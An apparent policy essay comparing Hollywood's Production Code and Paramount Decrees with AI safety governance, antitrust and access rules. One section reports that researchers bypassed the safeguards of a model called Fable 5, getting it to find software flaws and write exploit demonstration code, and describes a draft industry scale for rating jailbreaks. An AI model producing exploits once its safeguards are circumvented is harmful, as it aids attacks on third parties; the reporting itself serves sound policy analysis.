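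The leading film companies formed a trade association in 1922 and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. Hays campaigned against state censorship and persuaded the studios to promise better behaviour. In 1930 the association adopted the Production Code, drafted by Martin Quigley, a Catholic trade publisher, and Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest. The Code barred films that would "lower the moral standards of those who see it" and set detailed rules on crime, sex, drugs and religion.

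For four years the studios often got round these rules. When the association's reviewers objected to a film, its producer could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who might soon want their own films approved on appeal. In 1934 Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to avoid indecent films. The country had about 20 million Catholics, and the cardinal in Philadelphia told those in his archdiocese to stay away from film theatres altogether.

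That summer the association opened an approval office, the Production Code Administration, under Joseph Breen. A studio sent Breen's staff the script, received a list of changes, and later showed them the finished film. Approved films carried a seal. A member that released a film without one faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, where the heads of the film companies sat.

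The fine mattered less than losing access to theatres. The Big Five agreed not to show films without a seal, and they owned most first-run theatres in the large cities. In the earlier example of a $1 million film, losing the Big Five's theatres cost the producer $540,000 in rentals, more than twenty times the fine. Producers of cheap films had much less to lose, and some made lurid pictures about drugs or childbirth and showed them in independent theatres without a seal.

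The Code also had commercial uses. Reformers blamed block booking for forcing immoral films on small-town theatres and wanted Congress to ban it. The film historian Richard Maltby has stressed that the majors benefited from a public debate about morals rather than their business practices. By making cleaner films, the studios could answer the moral complaint and keep block booking.

### What the seal kept out

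A common standard also benefited the public. Families in Kansas and New York could expect much the same from a film with a seal. The studios did not have to trust one another to limit what their films showed, because Breen's office checked them all.

The Code's rules went far beyond what the law required. They banned any portrayal of sexual relationships between black and white people, even in states where such couples could legally marry. In 1936 MGM dropped a film of *It Can't Happen Here*, Sinclair Lewis's novel about an American dictatorship, after Breen warned the studio that the material was dangerous. Lewis blamed the Hays office, while MGM blamed the cost, so it is uncertain how much Breen's warning mattered.

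Outsiders had to put their films before a board of their competitors. Joseph Burstyn, who imported foreign films, requested a seal for the Italian film *Bicycle Thieves*. Breen wanted to cut a shot of a boy about to urinate against a wall and a scene in a brothel. Burstyn refused and appealed, but the board sided with Breen in 1950, the same year the film won an honorary Academy Award.

Antitrust law gave producers little help. Howard Hughes sued the association in 1946 for illegally restraining trade, after it objected to his advertisements for *The Outlaw* and moved to revoke the film's seal. A federal judge in New York refused to block the revocation.

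### Why the rules lost their force

Three events weakened the Code between 1948 and 1953. The Supreme Court's 1948 decision led the Big Five to give up their theatres. In 1952 Burstyn won *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson*, a case over another Italian film, *The Miracle*, which New York had banned as sacrilegious. The Court called film "a significant medium for the communication of ideas" and gave it the protection the Court had denied it in 1915. In 1953 United Artists released Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal. Breen had objected that it treated seduction too lightly. The Legion condemned the film and three states banned it, but it earned several times its cost.

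The *Burstyn* decision applied only to governments, so Breen could still refuse seals. The decision mattered because the threat of state censorship had been the studios' main reason for accepting the Code. The studios' loss of their theatres had a more direct effect. A chain that no longer belonged to a studio had no films of its own to protect, and it lost money if it turned away a popular film. Television made theatre owners even more eager to show films that people could not watch at home.

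It is hard to say how much each of these events contributed, because they all happened within a few years of one another. *The Moon Is Blue* is not a clean test of the effect of separating studios from theatres, since MGM's parent still owned the Loew's theatres in 1953. *The Outlaw* had drawn large audiences before any studio gave up its theatres, which suggests that a notorious film could always do well without a seal.

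The Code's later history is a reason not to attribute too much of its decline to the separation of studios from theatres. The majors kept submitting their films for approval for another fifteen years, though most no longer had theatres they could use to punish anyone. Agreement among the distributors and fear of the Legion and local censors were evidently enough to hold most expensive American films to the rules. The association relaxed the Code in 1956 and made an exception for *The Pawnbroker* in 1965. In 1966 MGM, a member, released *Blow-Up* through a subsidiary to avoid the rules. Age ratings replaced the Code in 1968. In *Hollywood v. Hard Core*, the historian Jon Lewis treats that change as mainly a business decision by companies that wanted to sell more adult films and still control the market.

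### Safety rules among AI developers

Each leading AI developer has published a safety framework. The framework describes the dangerous abilities the developer tests for, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer promises to have in place before releasing a model with those abilities. The developer writes the rules, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. According to the advocacy group ARI, each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this.

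Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research. In June 2026 Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the draft scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily others could find it. Neither the Forum nor the group drafting the ratings issues a seal of approval or can keep a model off the market.

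A stronger agreement would be harder to make, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. The table shows an invented example in which two labs each decide whether to slow down. Higher numbers are better, and lab A's result comes first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 7, 7 | 2, 9 |
| Lab A races | 9, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although both would get 7 if they could rely on each other to slow down. The same table describes a cartel if we replace "slows down" with "keeps prices high". A slowdown differs from a cartel in its effects on everyone else, which the table leaves out. A cartel costs customers money. A slowdown also has a downside for customers, who wait longer for better models, but it may protect them and many other people from an accident.

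American antitrust law does not readily accept that kind of trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court said that judges may ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition itself is bad for safety. Joint standards are easier to defend but still carry a risk. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a rival plastic product, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against them.

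Labs can therefore share information about a jailbreak fairly safely, but they run an antitrust risk if they agree on when to train the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the problem on 12 September 2026 in an essay that called on the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate safety talks between labs "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

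Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that run them on behalf of paying customers nationwide. As Huamani (2026) describes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers argue that the companies made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down development. They trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

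To win, the subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without making one. The July statement looks like especially weak evidence, because it asked the government to act and antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The September exchange is riskier for the companies because it concerned what they would do themselves, but it included nothing like the Code's approval office or fines.

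### Permission from Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a secret test of their hacking abilities. Developers can also work with the government to choose the partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

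An earlier draft had a 90-day period. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* how the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from technology leaders. One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

Ten days after the signing, the government sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export directive therefore had the effect of a product recall in the United States,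 three days after release.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the directive did not cover. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence. But if the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 gave very little protection against the technique in the report.

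On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Breen's office similarly allowed films to be released with changes.

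OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June but began with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 companies got access, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

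Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

Several critics call the result a licensing system. FAI, a think tank that works on technology policy, predicted this in *What Should Be Done* (2026), when Trump signed the order. One directive and one request are limited evidence of a system, and both models reached the public within three weeks. But OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost its best models overnight, and a developer in that position might well not feel free to refuse.

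Tillipman describes a quieter form of pressure through federal purchasing. The big labs want to sell to the government, and an agency can give a higher score to a supplier whose model has been through the review. It can later make the review a requirement. In cloud security, official guidance grew in this way into a programme that companies practically had to join to get federal business. Contractors can also pass the requirement on to suppliers that have never dealt with the government. The big theatre chains gave Breen's seal similar force, because a producer could legally do without it but needed the chains' business.

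### Hacking and bad morals

The case for withholding an AI model can be much stronger than the case for the Production Code was. People who disliked *The Moon Is Blue* could choose not to see it, but an AI model can help someone attack a hospital that has never used it. Some AI harms are also easier to measure. Testers can count the software flaws a model finds, whereas nobody could show that a comedy had lowered its audience's moral standards.

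The right measure is how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. A model might be very good at hacking and still add little danger if a dozen others are just as good. The industry's draft scale for jailbreaks includes this comparison, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government's test does, because it is secret. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Hollywood's Production Code was public, and writers learned to get around it by suggesting what they could not show.

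Political motives are harder to rule out when the reasons are secret. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns of a hypothetical case in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

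### Who can ignore the rules

A film producer who defied the Code lost access to the best theatres, but an open-weight developer faces no comparable barrier because it can post its model on the internet. According to Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about a week after the US government cleared GPT-5.6. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain points. A voluntary framework also cannot bind an unwilling developer, as an article at Just Security notes.

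A delay can still slow outsiders a little if they rely on distillation, because they have to wait until they can send questions to the new model. A 30-day delay for the leader may set them back by up to 30 days. The delay doesn't slow developers that reach the same level by their own methods.

The large cloud providers would be the nearest equivalent to the Big Five's theatres. The three biggest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all helping to draft the jailbreak standard. If they refused to host models that had not met a common safety standard, an open-weight developer could still publish its weights but would find it much harder to reach business customers. They have announced no such plan. An agreement to do this would probably be the most effective private safety rule available, but it would also invite an antitrust case.

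Small American developers may find government review more burdensome than the leaders do. Anthropic has promised the government dedicated staff and significant computing capacity for testing. If this costs $20 million a year, it would be about 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $81 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. Stout warned on the day of the signing that the review could become gatekeeping that favours incumbents, as ICLE reported in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026).

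### Who hears an appeal

Burstyn lost before the film companies' board but won before the Supreme Court, which could review the New York censors' decision because the censors were part of a government. In 1965 the Court went further in *Freedman v. Maryland*, requiring a state that wanted to stop a film to go to court quickly and prove its case there, instead of leaving the exhibitor to sue.

AI developers have no such assurance. The June order creates no rights a company could enforce in court. The export-control statute exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual judicial review, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but got its models back by negotiating. According to an article at Just Security, the courts would quickly block a permit system that had no basis in a statute. But a developer would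 have to be willing to sue, and a lawsuit could easily take longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable.

Whether *Freedman* applies to AI models is an open question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes similar safeguards on grounds of fairness. A developer would get written reasons, could appeal to a different authority, and could release the model if the review period ended without a decision.

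Companies that want early access have even less recourse. De Mooy counts roughly 100 approved organisations and finds no published criteria for joining. A small security company that the government leaves off the list has no decision to appeal and may never learn that anyone considered it.

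## What the Paramount Decrees did, and whether the remedy carries over

In 1938 the Justice Department sued all eight major studios, siding with theatre owners who could not get first-run films. The last of the studios came under a final decree nearly fourteen years later. The courts changed the remedy twice before they separated the Big Five from their theatres.

### Arbitration, then auctions

The Big Five first settled on 20 November 1940 through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. It let them keep their theatres but sent disputes over runs and clearances to arbitrators. The trial judges later praised the arbitrators' "rare efficiency", but arbitration dealt with one theatre's grievance at a time and left the overall system unchanged. Independent theatre owners kept complaining, according to EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters*. The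 government had kept the right to seek further remedies after three years, and in August 1944 it asked the studios to sell their theatres. They refused, and the trial began in October 1945.

In June 1946 three judges found that the majors had conspired to fix ticket prices and to keep a nearly uniform system of runs and clearances. The judges inferred an agreement among all eight from how closely the minimum prices in their licences matched. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this inference in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc. et al* (1948), holding that a conspiracy does not need an express agreement if companies plan to act together and then do so. What later happened to the theatres depended on this finding, because a company could legally make films and own theatres unless it used the combination to suppress competition.

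The trial judges ordered competitive bidding rather than making the studios sell their theatres. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, Hand (1949) recalled that they had thought a forced sale too harsh to impose before trying something milder. Where theatres in an area wanted bidding, a distributor had to offer each film to all of them. Each theatre named the run it wanted, the rental it would pay and the clearance it would accept, and the film went to the highest responsible bidder with a suitable theatre. A distributor could still keep a film for theatres in which it owned at least 95 percent.

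Bids like these are hard to compare. Suppose one theatre offers $1,000 for a film and wants thirty days' clearance, while its neighbour offers 35 percent of its takings and wants no clearance. The second bid brings in more rent if the film takes in over $2,857 at that theatre, but nobody knows the takings when the bids are made. The second bid also lets the distributor rent the film to a later-run theatre a month sooner. A distributor that wanted to favour a friend could defend almost any choice as a forecast, and a judge would have to make his own forecast to overrule it.

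Four of the Big Five were willing to accept the auctions. Paramount, the Little Three and several groups of independent theatre owners opposed them. So did the Justice Department, which had apparently proposed them. In its appeal, the department called the scheme "unenforceable", according to the Motion Picture Herald. The justices agreed in May 1948 and struck out the auctions. They thought that judges would end up running the film business, and that the theatres with the most money would win the best films anyway. Justice Frankfurter dissented from this part of the decision because he doubted that the Court understood the industry better than the judges who had spent fifteen months on the case.

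Without the auctions, the trial court had to reconsider what to do about the theatres. The justices told it to identify and undo what the conspiracy had achieved, even if that fell short of a national monopoly. Companies were not to keep theatres they had gained through illegal practices.

### Splitting the companies

RKO settled in November 1948 and Paramount in March 1949. Warner, Fox and Loew's fought on, but in July 1949 the trial court decided that they too had to separate from their theatres. In a passage printed in Harrison's Reports (1949), the court reasoned that an injunction would not be enough because integration had supplied the incentive to conspire. Warner and Fox accepted decrees in 1951 and Loew's in February 1952. The Little Three, which owned no theatres, had accepted licensing rules in 1950.

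Paramount's decree, *United States v. Paramount Pictures Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1949), shows how much a separation involves. Paramount had to dissolve and form a picture company and a theatre company with no directors in common. Its shareholders would own both at first, so a trustee held the theatre company's stock to keep them from running the two together. The companies also had to give up interests in at least 774 theatres, about half of those in which Paramount had a stake. Otherwise the new theatre company could have kept Paramount's local monopolies.

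The decree also regulated the picture company's licences. It banned minimum ticket prices and block booking, and required the company to license each film on the merits, theatre by theatre. It allowed franchises (multi-season contracts) only to help an independent theatre compete with one linked to a major.

The decrees differed on whether a film company needed the court's permission to buy theatres. The film companies of Warner, Fox and Loew's needed it, but those of Paramount and RKO did not, and neither did the Little Three (Torres, 2020, *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc., et al*). The test for permission was whether the purchase would unreasonably restrain competition (*Year book of motion pictures*, 1951).

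### How well the decrees worked

Conant views the decrees favourably, arguing that separating the studios from their theatres gave independent producers and theatres access to a market that the Big Five had largely closed to them. The growth of United Artists after 1949 supports this view, because the company released independents' films. The majors also increasingly financed and distributed films made by independent companies.

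Some of this would have happened anyway. The top income tax rate passed 90 percent during the war, so a star could keep far more by owning a production company and selling its films as capital assets than by drawing a salary. Independent production was therefore growing before any studio gave up its theatres. New managers also took over United Artists in 1951 and began to finance producers as well as release their films.

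Distribution did not become less concentrated, and the majors' combined share was slightly higher in 1964 than in 1949. Independent producers could show their films in more theatres but still usually needed a major to reach them.

Independent theatre owners were not satisfied either, and by 1953 they were complaining to a Senate committee about high film rentals. Distributors that no longer owned theatres had no reason to favour a chain, but they still had an incentive to charge each independent as much as it could pay. With fewer films coming out each year, theatres competed harder for the good ones.

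De Vany and Ross Eckert argued in 1991 that the courts had outlawed sensible ways to sell films whose popularity nobody could predict, and Silver takes a similar view of integration. Separation may have led studios to turn down films they would otherwise have made. Suppose a film costs $1 million and is expected to earn $950,000 in rentals, while the theatres that show it are expected to make a profit of $100,000. A studio with no theatres would lose $50,000 by making the film, but a company that owned all those theatres would gain $50,000.

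But no studio owned all the theatres that showed its films. If its own chain made a fifth of the theatre profit, the studio would still lose $30,000. Losing the theatre profits therefore probably stopped only a few films that were close to breaking even. Losing the theatres themselves may have mattered more, because a studio could borrow against them much more easily than against unreleased films.

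The studios' later behaviour is some evidence that owning theatres had become less useful. Paramount, Universal and Columbia were free to buy theatres throughout, and Disney was never under a decree. Several majors bought theatres in the 1980s, after antitrust officials became more lenient, but by 2020, according to Torres, no film distributor owned a major theatre. If integration had still offered large savings, at least one of them would probably have kept a chain. This is weaker evidence about the 1940s, when theatres were the only place to see a film.

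### Television and the suburbs

The decrees and television arrived within the same few years, so either could be blamed for the collapse in attendance after 1948. About 9 percent of American homes had a television in 1950 and 87 percent in 1960. David Waterman's *Hollywood's Road to Riches* (2005) emphasises television, which first took away much of the studios' audience and later brought them revenue from their films.

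Regulators paused the licensing of new stations from 1948 to 1952, which left many cities without television and allows a rough comparison with cities that had it. Erik Barnouw's *Tube of Plenty* reports that in 1951 film attendance fell by 20 to 40 percent in nearly every city with television, but held steady or rose elsewhere. This is strong evidence that television caused much of the damage, but it is not conclusive, because the cities with television were mostly large ones, where the suburbs were growing fastest and the Big Five's first-run theatres had been most important.

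Attendance had also begun to fall after 1946, when hardly anyone owned a television. Couples were having children and moving to suburbs far from the downtown movie palaces. Theatre owners followed them with drive-ins, whose number grew from about 100 at the end of the war to more than 4,000 in 1958.

Paramount separated from its theatres at the end of 1949, but MGM's parent, Loew's, took until 1959. MGM still made its first annual loss in 1957, while Paramount stayed profitable. This suggests that losing theatres was not the studios' main problem in the 1950s, but two companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and MGM's owners were fighting over control of the company at the time.

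Gil's comparisons of individual theatres deal with this problem better, because television drew customers from theatres of every kind. They suggest that separation brought more variety to the majors' former theatres but also higher ticket prices. Even these results could partly reflect the decline of downtowns, where the majors' theatres had been concentrated.

The decrees clearly changed who owned the theatres and made it easier to release a film without the Production Code's seal. Their effect on the number and quality of films the industry made is much less certain.

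### Why the decrees ended in 2020

The Justice Department asked the court to end the decrees as part of a review of old antitrust judgments. The department's *Federal Court Terminates Paramount Consent Decrees* puts the number of judgments it had ended or would soon end at nearly 800. More than eighty people and organisations commented on the film decrees, and many wanted to keep the rules. Judge Torres granted the request on 7 August 2020.

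Torres accepted that the decrees had ended the conspiracy and that the surviving companies were unlikely to revive it. Distributors now opened a big film in thousands of theatres at once, so there was no system of later runs to which they could confine independent theatres. Most theatres had several screens, and people could watch films at home. The decrees also bound only some competitors. Disney, which had the largest box office in 2018, had never been a defendant, and neither had Netflix.

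The law had changed too. In the 1940s the courts treated practices such as block booking as illegal whatever their effects. By 2020 they weighed the harm of most such practices against their benefits. Large companies also had to notify the government before merging.

Theatre owners replied that the decrees influenced even companies they did not bind, by showing what the courts would accept. Torres was not persuaded, because other antitrust law still applied, but kept the bans on block booking and circuit dealing (licensing a film to a whole chain at once) for two more years so that theatres could adapt. The other rules ended immediately.

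The government's first argument for ending the decrees was that they had worked, so the ruling does not imply that they were a mistake. Four years after the ruling, Sony, which owns Columbia, bought Alamo Drafthouse, a chain of about 35 cinemas. The end of the decrees did not make this possible, because Columbia had always been free to make such a purchase.

### Paramount and Warner Bros. merge

The decrees separated distributors from theatres but did not stop distributors from merging with one another. Disney bought Fox's film studio in 2019, while Fox's decree was still in force. The 2026 merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery was therefore a test of ordinary merger law, and its outcome did not depend on the 2020 ruling.

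Paramount and Warner Bros. agreed to merge in February. California and eleven other states sued to stop them on 13 July, a month after the Justice Department had approved the deal (Zimmermann, 2026, *California leads antitrust lawsuit to block Paramount-Warner Bros. merger*). The states alleged harm in three markets: the distribution of wide-release films, the distribution of films likely to be top earners, and the licensing of basic cable channels (California Attorney General's office, *That's Not All Folks*). The companies then promised not to merge until a court ruling or June 2027 (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger*).

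The dispute was again largely about what theatres pay for films. The states' *Paramount Complaint* (2026) describes theatres as relying on competition between the two studios when negotiating the split of ticket revenue, the length of a film's exclusive run and even minimum ticket prices, which the decrees had banned. One studio negotiating its own minimum is less serious than eight studios fixing prices together, but a theatre has fewer chances to refuse when there are fewer studios.

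European regulators looked at production and distribution separately. They found enough competing film producers in Europe but too much concentration in distribution (Mann, 2026, *EC conditionally approves Paramount/WBD deal*). Paramount distributed films in several countries through a joint venture with Universal, and its merger with Warner would have added Warner's films to that venture. The regulators approved the deal in July on condition that Paramount leave the venture in Europe.

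Cinema United, a theatre owners' group, first backed the lawsuit and then urged California to settle. The group wanted enforceable promises on the number of wide releases, exclusive runs and rental terms, according to Fox Business' *Movie theater group reverses course*. The parties settled on 21 September. Paramount promised to invest $1.5 billion in American films and to create a board to protect the editorial independence of CNN and CBS, as Fortune's *Paramount agrees invest $1.5 billion in domestic movies* (2026) reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Consent Decree* (2026) does not include an admission that the merger was illegal.

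Three days later the judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, told the states' lawyers that the court "isn't a rubber stamp" (Law360, *Paramount Judge Won't 'Rubber Stamp' States' Merger Deal*), but she approved the settlement on 30 September. Many critics thought its terms too weak (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*). The $81 billion merger closed on 6 October, and the combined company took the name Skydance (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*).

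This outcome reverses the choice the courts made in 1949, when they stopped relying only on supervising the majors' conduct and ordered changes in ownership. In 2026, the states accepted a change of ownership in return for promises about conduct.

### Four remedies for AI

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu drew a general rule from the history of film, telephones and broadcasting. He would separate the companies that create information, those that own the networks that carry it, and those that control the devices or venues through which people reach it. The rule would apply whether or not a company had done anything wrong, because its aim is to prevent any company from gaining power over all three. Narechania and Sitaraman make a similar case for AI, drawing on the law of railways and public utilities, which has long used separation, equal-treatment rules and public alternatives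 to private suppliers.

Rules set in advance have an advantage over a lawsuit, which can take years to resolve. A case as long as Paramount's that ended in December 2026 would have begun in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded.

| Remedy | What it would open | What it might cost | Supervision it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clouds from developers | Computing capacity for labs that own no cloud | Finance from cloud companies, and chips and models designed together | Heavy during the split, lighter afterwards |
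| Separate developers from apps | Frontier models for independent app makers | Direct sales without a second markup | Regular decisions about what counts as an app |
| Equal terms for access | Frontier models for independent app makers | A developer's freedom to ration capacity and reserve features | Constant checks on price, speed and features |
| Publicly funded compute | Computing capacity for universities and small developers | Public money, but no loss of integration | A fair way to choose who gets it |

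### Clouds and developers

A rule against owning both a cloud and a frontier developer would make Google give up either its cloud or Gemini, and Amazon either its cloud or Ergo. A strict version would also make Amazon and Microsoft sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Without its own models, a cloud company could no longer put its own chatbot first when chips were scarce, as Microsoft does with Copilot.

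A cloud provider separated from its AI lab could still promise most of its chips to one large lab. The Paramount Decrees dealt with the equivalent problem in film by limiting long franchises and circuit deals as well as theatre ownership, and a rule for AI would need similar limits on exclusive contracts. Separation also doesn't increase the supply of chips. If labs want 130 units of capacity and cloud providers have 100, a new rule can change which labs go without, but there will still be a shortage of 30 units.

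Barnett's point about Microsoft's backing of OpenAI applies here, because a ban on cloud companies investing in labs would make labs look for other backers. Developers that already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year could probably manage without that money, but new start-ups would find it harder.

Splitting Gemini from Google is a difficult case too, because Gemini might not be able to support itself as Paramount's studio and theatres each could after their split. Gemini has a small share of business spending on model APIs and would lose the support of Google's other businesses. If it then fell behind, customers would have two leading developers to choose from instead of three.

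Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly has little bearing on this remedy because it leaves out cloud computing, but it is relevant to rules for access to models.

### Developers and their apps

A rule that barred model developers from owning apps would force OpenAI to sell off ChatGPT and Anthropic to sell off Claude Code. Independent app makers would then no longer depend on a supplier that competed with them.

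Separating model developers from their tool businesses would protect independent toolmakers partly at the expense of programmers who use the tools. Suppose a programmer's monthly use of a model costs its developer $40 in inference and sells for $100 through the API, and running a coding tool costs another $20. An independent toolmaker has to charge at least $120 to cover its costs, while the model's developer can charge as little as $60 for its own tool. After separation, both toolmakers have to pay the API price, so both have to charge at least $120. Programmers lose the cheaper tool unless the developer cuts its API price, which competition from other developers might force it to do but the separation rule would not.

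The harder problem is deciding where a model ends and an app begins. Films and theatres were easy to tell apart, but models and apps overlap. A coding tool gives a model access to files and lets it run programs, and developers keep training models to do more of this work by themselves. If a model can plan a task, write the code and test it, most of the tool is in the model. An agency would have to redraw the line every few releases, and companies would lobby over each decision.

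A narrower rule could forbid large developers from buying successful app companies while letting them build their own apps. It would be much easier to enforce and would harm customers less. It would also let OpenAI and Anthropic keep ChatGPT and Claude Code.

### Equal terms for outside companies

Besanson and Celani would let developers keep their apps but require neutral inference, meaning that a developer must serve outside apps as well as it serves its own.

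Equal speed would be the easiest part of this to check. Suppose answers take two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and a developer makes rivals' answers 5 percent slower. An auditor with about 1,600 answers from each side would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No official in 1946 could test a film distributor's fairness so easily. But the auditor would need access to the developer's own systems, because the developer's app may not use the public API.

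Equal prices are harder to enforce. In the coding tool example, the developer could charge its own tool division $100 for the API and still sell the tool for $90. The division would report a $30 loss, but the company as a whole would make a $30 profit. A regulator would have to require a minimum gap between the price of the tool and the price of the API, and to set that gap it would have to estimate the cost of running a tool. The requirement might also block a price cut that programmers would welcome.

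Developers would also need exceptions so that they could refuse a customer who is distilling their model, limit a model with dangerous hacking abilities to vetted users, and ration capacity when chips run short. Each exception gives a developer a possible pretext for cutting off a rival. Anthropic cited scarce capacity when it withdrew Claude from Windsurf, and a regulator would have had to decide within days whether that was the real reason.

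These are much the same difficulties that led the justices to reject the auctions. Yet the decrees did require equal treatment, in that distributors had to license films theatre by theatre without discrimination. The studios were giving up their theatres at the time, so they would soon have none of their own to favour. Equal terms are harder to enforce when the supplier is also a competitor, as it would be in AI.

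If Goldstein and Salib are right that rivals quickly catch up, most app makers can switch models and do not need a neutral inference rule. The case for the rule is strongest for app makers that cannot easily switch.

### Publicly funded compute

Narechania and Sitaraman also favour public alternatives, which have no counterpart in the Paramount Decrees. The government would pay for data centres, or rent capacity in private ones, and share the computing power among researchers and small companies. This would not require breaking up any company or proving misconduct.

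The United States has tried this on a small scale. The National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in 2024, and a government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on such a resource over six years. At the top of Amodei's forecast, one training run costs $10 billion, so the whole proposed budget would pay for about a quarter of one. The money would be enough to support a great deal of academic research, including independent tests of the labs' models, but not to produce a fourth leading developer.

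Whoever allocates the machines also becomes a gatekeeper. A lottery or published criteria would limit favouritism. A private agreement between officials and a few preferred companies would have the same problems as selecting early users for new models.

### What the law would require

Paramount is a limited legal precedent for AI. The courts separated the studios from their theatres after finding a conspiracy, and no court has found that AI developers or cloud companies have conspired over access to models or computing power.

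Without a conspiracy, the government would usually have to prove that one company has monopoly power and has used it to shut out rivals. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1945 that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful and that 33 percent was too little. Anthropic's 55 percent of API spending is below the doubtful range, and rivals could easily win some of it back. The three largest cloud companies together have 63 percent of their market.

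A company can lose an antitrust case and still avoid being broken up. In 2001 an appeals court upheld much of the case against Microsoft but threw out an order to break up the company. In 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

Equal access is no easier to win in court. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that judges are badly placed to set the terms on which a company must deal with its rivals. It had raised a similar concern about film auctions. The Court left room for claims against a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. Windsurf's complaint somewhat resembles such a claim, but it would fail unless Anthropic had monopoly power.

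Merger law requires less proof, because the government only has to show that a purchase may substantially lessen competition. The law covers minority stakes as well as full takeovers, so it could reach Amazon's investment in Anthropic or Microsoft's in OpenAI. It could not separate OpenAI from ChatGPT or Anthropic from Claude Code, because the companies built those products themselves rather than buying them.

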